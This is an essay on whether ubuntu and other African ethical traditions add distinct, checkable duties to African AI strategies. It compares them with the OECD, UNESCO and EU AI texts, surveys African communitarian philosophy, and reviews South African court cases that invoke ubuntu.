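# African Ethical Traditions in National and Continental AI Strategies

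## AI strategies and the test for a distinct requirement

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical idea that people become fully human through their relations with others. Someone who lives by it sees caring for people and repairing broken relationships as a large part of being a good person.

Mauritius published Africa's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018. Other governments have since drawn up their own, and officials and scholars regularly present African values, especially ubuntu, as a foundation for them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft AI policy by July 2025. The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental strategy in July 2024.

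It is much harder to find what ubuntu obliges anyone to do about AI. The executive summary of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out fifteen areas of action. The tenth, on ethical principles, mentions ubuntu in brackets as one example of an African value that "respects collective community over individuality". The line names no ministry, regulator or company and does not specify what would count as compliance.

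Scholars disagree about how much to infer from such a line. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as prioritising African values such as ubuntu. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, argue that African AI instruments, including the continental one, mostly follow concepts from western intergovernmental organisations and do not embrace indigenous African value systems. They also summarise an article by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, who objects to reductive and superficial uses of ubuntu but thinks the continental text is heading in the right direction, at least in its ethical demand. Asking what the sentences that mention ubuntu require, and of whom, is more useful than counting how often the word occurs. A count would not settle the disagreement, because everyone involved can cite the same sentences.

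### What an AI strategy is

An AI strategy is a document in which a government or an intergovernmental organisation sets goals and planned actions for AI, usually without legal force. Some governments call theirs a policy. Yilma and Wodajo describe strategies as aspirational documents in which drafters set out the areas they intend to regulate in the coming years and how they hope to do so. Creating a regulator promised in a strategy, for example, still requires a law.

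A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. In most national systems, a regulation is a more detailed rule that a minister or agency makes under a statute. In European Union (EU) law, a regulation is a law that binds people directly in every member state, such as the AI Act. Soft law covers official principles, resolutions and recommendations that no court can directly enforce. The distinction between soft law and strategy is unclear. Okolo and Raji class African strategies as soft law, while Yilma and Wodajo treat a strategy as a plan that comes before any law, soft or hard. One document often contains both plans for what its author will do and recommendations for how people should behave.

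Strategies can lead to binding law. The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and hinted at legislation in a coordinated plan that December. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In 2025, Yilma and Wodajo found little sign of strategies leading to law in Africa. They identified a draft AI law in Ethiopia that largely adopts the EU's approach, and a proposed law in Morocco, which had no prior AI strategy. Okolo and Raji also identify bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya.

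Most people who write AI strategies are civil servants, and they get considerable outside help. In Ethiopia, a state AI institute is responsible for formulating policy and legislation, developing AI products for sale, and regulating private AI research. The African Union Commission, the African Union's secretariat, led work on the continental strategy through its infrastructure and energy department. The Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed the result. In the acknowledgments, the African Union lists a contributor from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a separate body that oversees the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. It also thanks UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, for technical support.

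The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, also held a dialogue with the continental strategy's drafters in March 2024, four months before the endorsement. In March 2026 it convened officials and experts from 12 African countries in Nairobi, with French and British support. According to the OECD's *AI Governance in Africa*, the workshop fed into a toolkit for writing AI policies that match the OECD's own principles. This outside help makes some resemblance between the African and international texts unsurprising, though it doesn't prove that African drafters copied anything.

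A document's purpose also affects how much can be inferred from what it omits. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the African Union Commission, told the Executive Council in July 2024 that the continental strategy and a companion text would serve as "advocacy instruments" in United Nations negotiations on digital policy. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the strategy hardly counts as a governance instrument. That may be slightly overstated, since the strategy also asks member states to write national strategies and proposes new regional bodies. But a document written partly to state a negotiating position will probably contain few duties of any kind, so the absence of an ubuntu-based duty from the strategy is weaker evidence than its absence from a bill.

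### Three international texts for comparison

Whether an African value has added a requirement depends on which requirements already existed. Three texts cover most of them.

The oldest is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles, which ministers revised in May 2024. It contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The text is soft law, but the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their best to carry it out. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles after the 2024 update. In 2021, Egypt became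 the first African country to endorse them, as the OECD notes in its review of Egyptian AI policy.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, is longer and more demanding, but they apply it voluntarily. It begins with four values, which serve as motivating ideals. Ten principles make the values more concrete, and eleven areas of policy action translate the principles into actions for governments and companies. African texts that invoke ubuntu tend to state the ideal but omit the steps from it to action.

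One of the four UNESCO values, living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, comes close to ubuntu. UNESCO explains this value by saying that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when all its parts can thrive. This relational language entered the text between 2019 and 2021. UNESCO also asks for respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data, for local communities to take part in environmental AI projects, and for research into how particular ethical frameworks apply in particular cultures. A later African document has to go beyond both the relational language and these provisions to add a distinct requirement, so a clause that merely calls for community participation would not qualify.

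The EU AI Act is the only binding law of the three. It sorts AI systems into four tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, according to Okolo and Raji) and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Objectives, target group and application timeline*, the main duties of German companies are to classify their systems by risk, keep documentation, prove conformity, tell users when they are dealing with AI, manage risks and submit to supervision.

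Much of the Act does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

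The delay also covers the Act's impact assessment. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as must anyone who uses such a system to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists this duty in Chapter III, Section 3, among the postponed rules. The duty is already law, but nobody has to carry out an assessment under it until December 2027.

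| Duty | OECD Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Those who build or run AI should respect equality and non-discrimination | They should minimise biased outcomes, and victims should have a remedy | Providers of high-risk systems must detect, prevent and correct bias |
| Transparency | People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its output | People should know when AI informs a decision and be able to ask for reasons | Synthetic media must carry a label; rules also cover chatbots |
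| Accountability | Data, processes and decisions should be traceable | A person or legal entity should answer for every stage, with audits | Companies must document systems and prove conformity; authorities supervise |
| Impact assessment | None by that name, but risk management at every phase | Governments should set a procedure, particularly for public authorities | Public authorities, and users in credit and insurance, must assess effects on rights |
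| Risk tiers | None | None, but no social scoring or mass surveillance | Four |

### The test

A distinct requirement is a checkable duty on a named actor that rests on an African ethical value and is absent from the main international AI texts. Three questions decide whether a clause contains one:

1. Does the text give a named actor a duty that an outsider could check?
2. Is that duty missing from the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the EU AI Act?
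3. Does the text, or the record of its drafting, derive the duty from an African value?

A value creates a distinct requirement if the answer to all three questions is yes. If the value only introduces or justifies a text, and nobody has to do anything differently because of it, its use is framing.

The test counts a category such as "public hospitals" or "lenders" as a named actor, but not "all stakeholders". The duty need not be legally binding, since almost every strategy would fail if that were required. If a ministry undertakes to publish something by a certain date, the public can check whether it did, even if no court would enforce the commitment. A duty counts as missing from the three comparison texts if somebody could follow all of them to the letter and still breach it. This is a better check than looking for identical wording, which is too strict, or a shared theme, which is too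 loose.

The question about derivation distinguishes requirements based on African ethics from those based on African circumstances. Okolo and Raji point out that the continental strategy treats environmental harm as a separate category of risk, which they connect with pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. Such pollution is a good reason for a rule about electronic waste or the water that data centres use, but any government with polluted rivers could give the same reason without relying on ubuntu.

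A test for novelty gives no credit for shared principles, even though Ubuntu may support non-discrimination as strongly as European legal thought does. Any African ideas that entered the UNESCO text would even lower the score of later African documents. Failing the test therefore shows that the duty would exist without the African value, not that the value is insincere or unimportant. Nyabola's argument, as Yilma and Wodajo report it, suggests a more basic objection. She wants to rethink the worldview beneath AI governance, while a clause-by-clause comparison takes European and international texts as its standard. This is a real limitation, but a different worldview should eventually change what some ministry or company has to do, and that change should be visible in a text or a decision.

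The effect of a value like ubuntu may well appear first in a decision by a court or agency. Interpretive use is the use of a value to decide how an existing rule applies, and South African judges have used ubuntu this way in cases unrelated to AI. Suppose a data protection law requires "fair" processing, and a regulator, citing ubuntu, rules that a lender may not mark down an applicant because her relatives have missed payments. The lender has to change its system, even though the law contains no new duty. This use goes beyond framing because the value affects who wins or loses, but it falls short of a distinct requirement because the next regulator may read "fair" differently and a company could not have learned the rule from the text.

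Two invented clauses show how the test works. Here is one that passes:

> A lender that uses AI to refuse credit must, within 30 days, offer the applicant a meeting to contest the refusal. Members of the applicant's household or savings group may contest it alongside the applicant, and the lender must keep a record of the outcome. This duty follows from ubuntu, since a refusal also harms people whose lives are closely tied to the applicant's.

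The invented clause names lenders, and an inspector could ask for the records. The closest provision is UNESCO's, which lets an individual make submissions to a staff member who can correct a decision. A lender could set up that procedure but hear every applicant alone, which would break the invented rule. The OECD wording on information for "those adversely affected" might cover relatives, but it doesn't give them a meeting. The clause's second sentence cites the idea from which the requirement is derived, and the group hearing does follow from that idea.

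Here is one that fails:

> In the spirit of ubuntu, all stakeholders shall ensure that AI is fair, transparent and accountable, and that no community is left behind.

The clause doesn't say who must act or give an inspector anything specific to check, and the three comparison texts already cover its content. Removing its first five words would leave the obligation unchanged. Better drafting would not necessarily make the requirement distinct. If the clause required the health ministry to publish an ethical impact assessment before using any AI system, the duty would be concrete and easy to check, but it could have come from UNESCO, and ubuntu would still serve only as framing.

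## Ubuntu in philosophy and South African law, 1984 to 2020

People usually explain ubuntu by starting with the proverb "a person is a person through other persons." Kamga, who writes on ubuntu as a source of South African law, gives the isiZulu as *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* and the Sesotho as *motho ke motho ka batho ba bang*. The proverb sounds circular in English because it uses "person" in two senses, and philosophers draw two quite different claims from it.

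In a chapter of Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz explains one claim about what people are, namely that a human being's identity depends on a community, causally and even metaphysically. A child gets her language, name and first idea of a good life from other people, and she would be someone else without them.

The other claim is about how to live. Here "person" is a term of praise, and the proverb is an instruction to become a good person by supporting others. Metz quotes Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who explained that people who say someone has ubuntu mean that the person is generous, hospitable and compassionate. On this reading, a cruel man is a human being who has not yet become much of a person. Philosophers use the term "relational personhood" for both the idea that relations with others constitute a person and the idea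 that they make a person morally complete.

The observation that people depend on each other doesn't establish that they have duties to each other. A gangster may owe his identity to his gang, but it doesn't follow that he should be loyal to it. Deriving a duty from ubuntu also requires a moral premise, and philosophers disagree about what that premise is.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, reports that people began to describe ubuntu with this proverb only in the early 1990s, although the word is much older. The philosophical argument about persons and communities started earlier, and the two men who shaped it came from Nigeria and Ghana.

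### Menkiti, Gyekye and Metz

In a 1984 essay, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that in African thought "it is the community which defines the person as person", as quoted in *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals*. He contrasted this view with Western definitions based on a fixed quality, such as rationality or memory. For Menkiti, people acquire personhood gradually by taking on obligations, and they can fail at it. A newborn is human but not yet fully a person. If people gain their standing by meeting obligations, duties come before rights. This is radical communitarianism, the view that the community comes before the individual.

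Philosophers still disagree about whether Menkiti's view of the person is metaphysical or moral. Bernard Matolino reads it as the metaphysical claim that the community literally constitutes the person. Ikuenobe (2017), in *Matolino's misunderstanding of Menkiti's African moral view of the person and community*, defends it as a moral view about what it takes to live well. The metaphysical reading makes it hard to explain how someone who disagrees with her community could have an independent standpoint, while the moral reading allows her one but ranks her duties above it.

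The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti had gone too far. Gyekye's *Person and community in African thought* (2002), an essay first published in 1992, is the standard reply. Gyekye accepted that people are social by nature, but he pointed out that they can also, by nature, reason, judge and choose, so they can examine a practice they grew up with and reject it. He cited a saying of the Akan people of Ghana that compares a clan to a group of trees, which look like one mass from a distance but stand separately when seen up close. His moderate communitarianism gives the community and individual rights equal standing. It puts heavy weight on duties, but never "to the detriment of individual rights" (quoted by Metz).

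Defenders of Menkiti often say that Gyekye takes his account of rights from Western philosophy, where people have rights simply because of their natural capacities. That seems a weak objection if the Akan recognised such capacities, and the saying about the trees is some evidence that they did. A more serious objection, also common, is that Gyekye gives rights and communal duties equal standing, so when they conflict, his theory doesn't determine which prevails until somebody weighs them.

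In a 2007 article and its revised version in Ukpokolo's collection, Metz looked for a single principle that would explain moral judgments common south of the Sahara. He listed twelve such judgments. Africans and Westerners share six of them to about the same extent, for instance that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break a promise for a trivial gain. The other six are, he says, more common among Africans. They include the views that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make policy in the face of dissent when one could seek consensus, to make retribution a central aim of criminal justice, to ignore communal norms, and to fail to marry and have children.

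Metz then tested six principles against the list. He argues that Gyekye's combination of welfare and rights fails because it can't explain the value of consensus. Majority voting is often a more efficient way to make people better off, but many Africans still think consensus is morally preferable. He also rejects the most common reading of ubuntu in the literature, that people should develop their own humanity through others. It implies that my ultimate reason to help you is that helping makes me a better person. Metz thinks the better explanation is that helping is good for you.

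That leaves harmony, which exists between people rather than inside any one of them. In the 2007 article, Metz analysed it as shared identity plus solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and coordinate what they do. They show solidarity when they care how each other's lives go and act for each other's sake. Either can exist without the other. Someone who sends money anonymously to strangers shows solidarity without shared identity. Soldiers under a brutal officer may have a strong sense of "we" with him although he cares nothing for them. Harmony requires both, and it resembles friendship or a good family.

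A principle based on this value can require people either to promote harmony, by bringing about as much of it as possible, or to honour it, by treating others harmoniously even when doing otherwise would produce more harmony overall. For example, a town might grow closer by driving out one unpopular family. A principle of promoting harmony would permit this if the rest of the town became united enough, but a principle of honouring it would not. In the revised chapter, Metz calls the purely promotional version the most promising one in the existing literature but says that it needs revision. Oyowe recounts that Metz added a constraint because promoting friendly relationships might sometimes justify sacrificing basic rights. If harmony is the only basic value, however, it is unclear where the constraint comes from. Metz's best answer is probably to give up promotion altogether, and the 2007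 article already refers to respecting harmonious relationships.

Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, doubts that this method can show what ubuntu is, because if ubuntu is a virtue, as Tutu's use of the word suggests, then a principle about right acts describes something else. Metz claims only that his principle fits the twelve judgments better than its African rivals do, not that it is true or that most Africans hold it.

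### A dissenter and her field

Suppose fifty households in a farming village want to dig an irrigation canal that would raise everyone's harvest. Forty-nine agree on the route, but the fiftieth, a widow, refuses. The route crosses her field, where her parents are buried. May the village council dig the canal anyway?

None of the three philosophers discusses this case, but their principles imply different answers. On Menkiti's view, she should probably give way. Her duty to contribute to the common good comes before her right to the field, and her standing as a person depends partly on meeting such duties. The council ought to treat her decently, but it may build the canal even if she refuses.

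Gyekye would give her objection weight of its own. She has a duty to help with the canal, and the council could reasonably ask her for labour or money. But her claim to the field and her reasons for refusing have the same standing as the village's interest, so the council has to show that this canal, on this route, matters enough to override them. It might succeed if famine were approaching, but it should fail if the canal would only modestly improve the harvest.

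Under Metz's principle, what matters is how the council and the widow treat each other. If the council sends in the diggers, it divides her from her neighbours and shows little concern for what she cares about. If she refuses to discuss the matter, she too fails to treat her neighbours as people with whom she shares a life. Both sides therefore have to keep talking, and the council has to look for another route or a way of moving the graves that she can accept. Neither of the other views supports this procedural duty so directly. The principle is less helpful once talks have failed. A council that only promoted harmony could then weigh forty-nine contented households against one, but a council that honoured harmony would have to explain how coercing the widow is compatible with respecting her.

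Two of the judgments on Metz's list are also in tension here, since one condemns overriding dissent and the other condemns flouting communal norms. Metz notes that critics call ubuntu's restrictions on individual liberty its "dark side". Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) reports a feminist version of this worry, that patriarchal readings of ubuntu may reproduce the marginalisation of women. Much therefore depends on who sits on the village council.

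### Is ubuntu obsolete?

In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that ubuntu belonged to small, close communities that have largely disappeared. Yilma quotes their claim that "industrialisation and modernity" displaced the natural and traditional context in which ubuntu existed. Matolino and Kwindingwi also argued that political elites had revived ubuntu from above, and that these elites' appeals to it narrowed public discussion of how South Africans should live.

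Metz replied the following year that neither point supports their conclusion. He argued that politicians can misuse a sound idea, and that an ethic may be a good guide for people who don't live in the kind of society that produced it. Readers of Aristotle would agree, though they don't live in Greek city-states. Metz thought scholarly and political work on ubuntu was only beginning.

Metz seems right about the philosophy, because a principle can be worth following even if few people follow it. But policymakers often claim that Africans already believe in ubuntu and that a rule based on it will therefore have public support. That claim is about present-day societies, so Matolino and Kwindingwi's argument bears on it directly. Yilma adds similar evidence, citing writers who point to repeated attacks on African migrants in South Africa. Such attacks make it harder to describe ubuntu as the country's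 settled practice, though they don't refute it as an ethic.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Tutu chaired, is the standard example of ubuntu put into practice by a modern state. It heard testimony about political crimes under apartheid, and perpetrators who disclosed them fully could receive amnesty. Many authors credit ubuntu with this choice of reconciliation over punishment, but according to Yilma, Christian Gade found in his empirical research that ubuntu played no significant role in the process and that the commission made no conscious attempt to use it.

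The TRC's final report complicates Gade's finding, because it has a section headed "Ubuntu: promoting restorative justice" and lists restoring the dignity of victims among the commission's principal tasks. The report and the finding are compatible if commissioners used ubuntu to explain their work but not to make decisions. The amnesty came out of the negotiations that ended apartheid, and without it there might have been no settlement. Under Gade's finding, the commission's use of ubuntu counts as framing, in the terms used for AI strategies.

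### From the interim constitution to the death penalty

Ubuntu entered South African law in the last passage of the 1993 interim constitution. The passage describes a need for understanding and reparation instead of vengeance and retaliation, and for "ubuntu but not for victimisation". The drafters didn't define the word, but they attached a provision for amnesty to the passage.

The final constitution of 1996 doesn't contain the word "ubuntu". Ramalekana, in *The Uses of Ubuntu under the South African Constitution* (2026), notes that some critics see the omission as part of a continuing destruction of African ways of knowing. She adds that they overlook the judges who have tried to restore ubuntu through interpretation. Those judges had no text on ubuntu to interpret, so almost everything it means in South African law comes from their opinions.

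The first important case was *S v Makwanyane* (1995), in which the Constitutional Court considered whether the death penalty for murder was lawful under the interim constitution. About 400 people were then under sentence of death, and the Attorney General argued that the public overwhelmingly wanted to keep the penalty. All eleven judges found it unconstitutional.

Arthur Chaskalson, the Court's president, wrote the main judgment. He weighed the destruction of life and dignity, the arbitrariness of death sentences and the chance of error against what executions might achieve. The state could not show that executions deterred murder better than life imprisonment, which left retribution as a justification. He said the closing passage was mainly about political reconciliation but still relevant, and that a society consistent with ubuntu would want to prevent crime, not to kill criminals to get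 even. He therefore gave retribution less weight than life and dignity.

Several colleagues went further in separate opinions. Pius Langa described ubuntu as a culture in which people owe each other respect and another person's life is at least as valuable as one's own. Tholakele Madala connected it with rehabilitation, which execution makes impossible. Yvonne Mokgoro quoted the proverb and called ubuntu a value that runs "like a golden thread across cultural lines".

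The Court would almost certainly have reached the same decision without ubuntu. Johann Kriegler and John Didcott reached it from the rights in the constitution, without relying on ubuntu, and Chaskalson's point about deterrence would have been enough for most of the others. Ubuntu guided interpretation by reducing the weight the Court gave to one argument.

The judges' understanding of ubuntu in this case was much closer to Gyekye's than to Menkiti's. They gave little weight to the public's wish to execute murderers, which should have counted for a great deal if ubuntu simply put the community first. Langa wrote that a culture of rights must protect even "the worst among us", and Mokgoro distinguished enduring values from changing public opinion.

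The judges may not have had good evidence for their reading. Counsel for the Black Advocates Forum told the Court that it could not decide the case without evidence about the views of the Black majority. Madala rejected anything like an opinion poll but agreed that courts should research traditional African jurisprudence. Mokgoro regretted that nobody had properly argued the point. So the Court gave ubuntu its first legal meaning without hearing evidence about how the communities that used the word understood it. Mokgoro thought that ubuntu might operate differently in different communities.

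Mokgoro wrote that the idea of inherent human dignity in international law was no different from what ubuntu embraces. That helped her colleagues accept ubuntu, but it also made ubuntu easy to do without, because the constitution already protected dignity. Ramalekana criticises the courts for treating ubuntu this way and calls their use of it haphazard and under-theorised. She thinks that serious engagement with African philosophy would have forced them to face the tension between its communal side and the more individualistic rights in the constitution. The word itself is part of the difficulty. In *Ubuntu and the Law in South Africa*, Mokgoro (1998) held that ubuntu resists precise definition and that one recognises it on seeing it, which is a hard standard for a lower court to apply.

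### Evictions and apologies

The communal side had more influence in *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004). Sixty-eight people had built shacks on undeveloped private land in a suburb, most of them after being evicted elsewhere. Eight of the families had lived there for eight years. The municipality asked for an eviction order after 1,600 members of the public signed a petition. A statute allows such an order only if it is "just and equitable". The municipality argued that the occupiers could register for its housing programme like everyone else, and that it owed them nothing more.

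Writing for a unanimous Constitutional Court, Justice Albie Sachs said that the spirit of ubuntu "suffuses the whole constitutional order" and combines individual rights with a communitarian philosophy. He wrote that the statute requires courts to bring grace and compassion into the formal structures of the law. He concluded that it would not ordinarily be just and equitable to grant a municipality an eviction order without proper discussions and, where appropriate, mediation. He also placed a duty on the occupiers to help look for a solution and not to see themselves as helpless victims.

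This is very close to what Metz's principle requires of the village council. It also gives municipalities a duty that outsiders can check, since they can find out whether a municipality has talked to the people it wants to move. It is less certain how far this duty rests on ubuntu. Sachs didn't mention the word in the part of the judgment on mediation, where he relied on dignity, the cost of litigation and the use of mediation in labour disputes. But his reasons for mediation also include the "good neighbourliness" that he linked with ubuntu, which suggests that one idea influenced the other.

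The Court refused the eviction. Sachs gave four reasons: the occupiers had been there a long time, nobody needed the land for anything else, the municipality had made no significant attempt to listen to them, and they were a small group in genuine need. Most of these reasons come from the statute, so the families would probably have stayed without ubuntu. Ubuntu mainly affected how the Court interpreted "just and equitable", and its influence continued in a later eviction judgment, where Justice Johann Van der Westhuizen cited the passage and treated ubuntu as relevant to interpreting both the constitution and the statute.

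In *Dikoko v Mokhatla* (2006), a municipal manager sued a mayor for defamation. The mayor had run up a grossly excessive bill on a municipal cellphone and blamed the manager in front of a public accounts committee. According to Legalbrief, the manager won R110,000, and the mayor's appeal failed. Mokgoro and Sachs considered whether money was the right remedy. Both thought that ubuntu favoured restoring the relationship, and that courts should revive the *amende honorable*, an old European remedy in which the wrongdoer retracts and apologises. Sachs thought the manager deserved a retraction and an apology but not R110,000.

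Ubuntu guided two judges' view of the remedy in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Dikoko v Mokhatla* (2006), but they didn't persuade their colleagues. Mokgoro wrote for the majority on the merits, while Dikgang Moseneke wrote for the majority on damages, and the full award stood. Ubuntu did affect the outcome of a later case, *Le Roux v Dey* (2011), in which a man sued for defamation and hurt feelings. The Court reduced the damages to R25,000 and ordered the defendants to apologise unconditionally. Apology as a legal remedy also has medieval European origins, so it is difficult to say how much of the change was due to ubuntu.

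Skelton's *Face to face* reads the eviction and defamation judgments as part of Sachs's work on restorative justice, which aims to repair harm by bringing the parties together. *Reflections on Judicial Views of uBuntu* (Himonga, Taylor and Pope, 2013) finds the same theme across several areas of law and is more positive than Ramalekana about how far ubuntu has become part of South African legal reasoning. Both assessments can be right, because judges have used ubuntu fairly consistently to favour repair over punishment but far less consistently for other purposes.

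Parliament took up the restorative idea in the Child Justice Act of 2008, which covers children accused of crimes. One of the Act's stated objects is to promote the spirit of ubuntu in the child justice system, and unlike the drafters of the interim constitution, Parliament specified how. Officials and courts are to foster children's sense of dignity and worth, hold them accountable while protecting victims and the community, support reconciliation, and involve families, victims and sometimes neighbours so that the child can return to the community. Under later sections, for example, a magistrate can send a case to a family group conference, where the child, the victim and their families work out how the child will make amends. Both the child and the victim must consent to the conference.

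Because Parliament listed ubuntu among the objects of the Act, courts can use it to interpret every other section. Ubuntu may not be the source of the Act's procedures, however. Family group conferences came to South Africa from New Zealand, which introduced them by statute in 1989 and drew partly on Māori practice. The drafters could have adopted them for the same reasons New Zealand did. The consent rule prevents the community from imposing reconciliation on a victim who doesn't want it.

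### Contracts

Contract law is the hardest test for ubuntu, because courts put a high value on certainty in contracts and the parties are often companies. In *Everfresh Market Virginia v Shoprite Checkers* (2011), a shop's lease allowed it to renew at a rent to be agreed later. The landlord wanted the premises back and refused to negotiate. Agreements to agree are generally unenforceable at common law, so the shop asked the Constitutional Court to develop the law to require a party who has promised to negotiate to do so in good faith.

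Moseneke, for the majority, refused to hear the appeal because the shop had raised the constitutional argument too late. He nevertheless wrote that contract law needed to incorporate constitutional values, including ubuntu. Zak Yacoob, in the minority, would have sent the case back to the High Court. He observed that colonial legal traditions had shaped South African contract law and thought that its development should take account of the values of the majority of the population. The shop lost, and the majority's remarks on ubuntu did not affect the outcome, but they gave future litigants a reason to try the argument again.

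*Beadica 231 CC v Trustees for the time being of the Oregon Trust* (2020) involved four small businesses, set up under a black economic empowerment scheme, that rented premises from a trust. They could renew their leases by giving notice at least six months before expiry. They missed the deadline, and the trust told them to leave, which threatened to destroy the businesses. They argued that enforcing the deadline would be unfair.

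Leona Theron, writing for the majority, accepted that ubuntu, along with fairness and reasonableness, informs public policy, and that courts may refuse to enforce a contract that offends public policy. But she held that a judge can't set a term aside merely because enforcing it seems unfair or harsh. The tenants had not explained why they missed the deadline, so they lost. Margie Victor, an acting judge, dissented and gave ubuntu much more weight. She connected it with substantive equality and the purpose of the empowerment scheme, and would have ruled for the tenants.

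Of these cases, *Beadica* comes closest to one in which ubuntu might have decided the outcome. The majority treated ubuntu as one of several values behind an existing rule, and it guided how they stated the rule without changing the result. Victor considered it a substantial reason to keep four businesses open. The disagreement resembles the gap in Gyekye's theory, since both sides accepted that the individual bargain and the communal value mattered, but they could not use ubuntu to determine how much weight to give each.

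### Other traditions, and whose ethics is "African"

Metz notes in Ukpokolo's collection that Bantu languages across sub-Saharan Africa have cognates of *ubuntu* with related ideas, such as *hunhu* in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, and *utu* in Swahili. An East African government wanting to cite a local value could use *utu* and mean much the same thing.

*Ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood", is a more political idea than ubuntu. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, used the word for his African socialism, and his government adopted it as national policy in 1967. The policy involved common ownership, shared work and life in planned villages. When too few people moved voluntarily, the state moved millions of them in the 1970s, many by force. This history suggests that communal values can cause harm even when they are vague.

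*Teranga* is a Wolof word for hospitality and generosity towards guests and strangers, and it is central to how Senegalese people describe their country. *Ma'at* was the ancient Egyptian concept of truth, justice and the right order of the world, which rulers had a duty to uphold. Philosophers have done far more to develop ubuntu into a general theory of right action than to develop either of these.

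The Egyptian example raises a problem with the phrase "African ethics". Metz uses it for values associated with the largely Black, Bantu-speaking peoples south of the Sahara, and he expressly excludes the Arabs of North Africa and white Afrikaners. He describes these values as tendencies and doesn't suggest that every African society shares them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics* uses "African" more loosely, for salient features of African moral life and thought in general. Either usage is reasonable if the philosopher defines it.

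Metz's definition is more awkward for a continental organisation because, as Yilma points out, it excludes about a dozen member states of the African Union. Yilma also doubts that ubuntu is as prominent as its supporters suggest, even in southern Africa. He mentions the suggestion that ubuntu descends from *ma'at*, which would include North Africa, but regards it as a fringe view. Even if this history were correct, it would show little about what people in Cairo or Algiers believe today.

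## Scholars apply African ethics to AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 and 2019, most writing about AI in Africa dealt with its possible benefits and risks for the continent. A few writers called for AI that reflects African values, without saying which values or what would change. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz complained that there was "literally nothing as yet" on applying AI in light of indigenous African values. This was slightly overstated, since Sabelo Mhlambi's paper on ubuntu and AI had come out the year before. The literature has grown quickly since, and much of it starts from an argument about whose knowledge counts.

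### The epistemic injustice argument

Some versions of the argument describe a "digital colonisation" of Africa, and others an "ethical colonialism". Most of them share four premises:

1. The principles that govern AI, and the values that engineers build into it, come mainly from Western thought.
2. Leaving out African thought wrongs Africans.
3. It also distorts the technology, which then serves Africans badly.
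4. African ethics, above all ubuntu, can repair the wrong and improve the technology.

The evidence for Western dominance is mostly about authorship. Yilma notes that none of the recent large surveys of AI ethics guidelines found any from African organisations. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, which found guidelines converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Most of the guidelines came from rich, Western countries, but that doesn't make a principle such as avoiding harm Western, and Jobin's team also found wide disagreement about what the five principles meant. Autonomy is a better example of a Western principle. Writers on AI took it from medical ethics, where it usually means that an individual decides without undue pressure from others, an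 idea that suits some societies better than others.

The claim that exclusion wrongs Africans draws on the British philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice about the speaker, as when a jury disbelieves an honest defendant because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to explain its own experience, because the group had little part in forming the society's concepts. Before anyone coined the term "sexual harassment", for example, women who suffered it struggled to say what was wrong, sometimes to themselves as well as to others.

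Yilma classes the exclusion of African ethics as mainly testimonial injustice, with people discounting the ideas because they come from Africa. This is hard to prove. Testimonial injustice involves prejudice, and a committee may overlook African philosophy because of ignorance, haste or a small travel budget. Fricker also allows for a pre-emptive form, in which prejudice keeps people from asking a group for its views, and this seems closer to what African scholars describe.

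The hermeneutical kind may fit even better, although Yilma sets it aside. Suppose a phone company sells anonymised data on the movements of people in one village, and the buyer uses it to decide where not to open a clinic. If the guidelines cover only individual privacy and consent, the villagers have no recognised name for their complaint as a group.

The same example helps support the premise that Western values distort AI. To show this, critics need harms that those values would lead people to overlook, and harms to groups through data are the best candidates. Critics often cite biased systems, such as object detectors that miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones. That is a serious fault, but anyone who accepts the OECD's principle of fairness can already condemn it.

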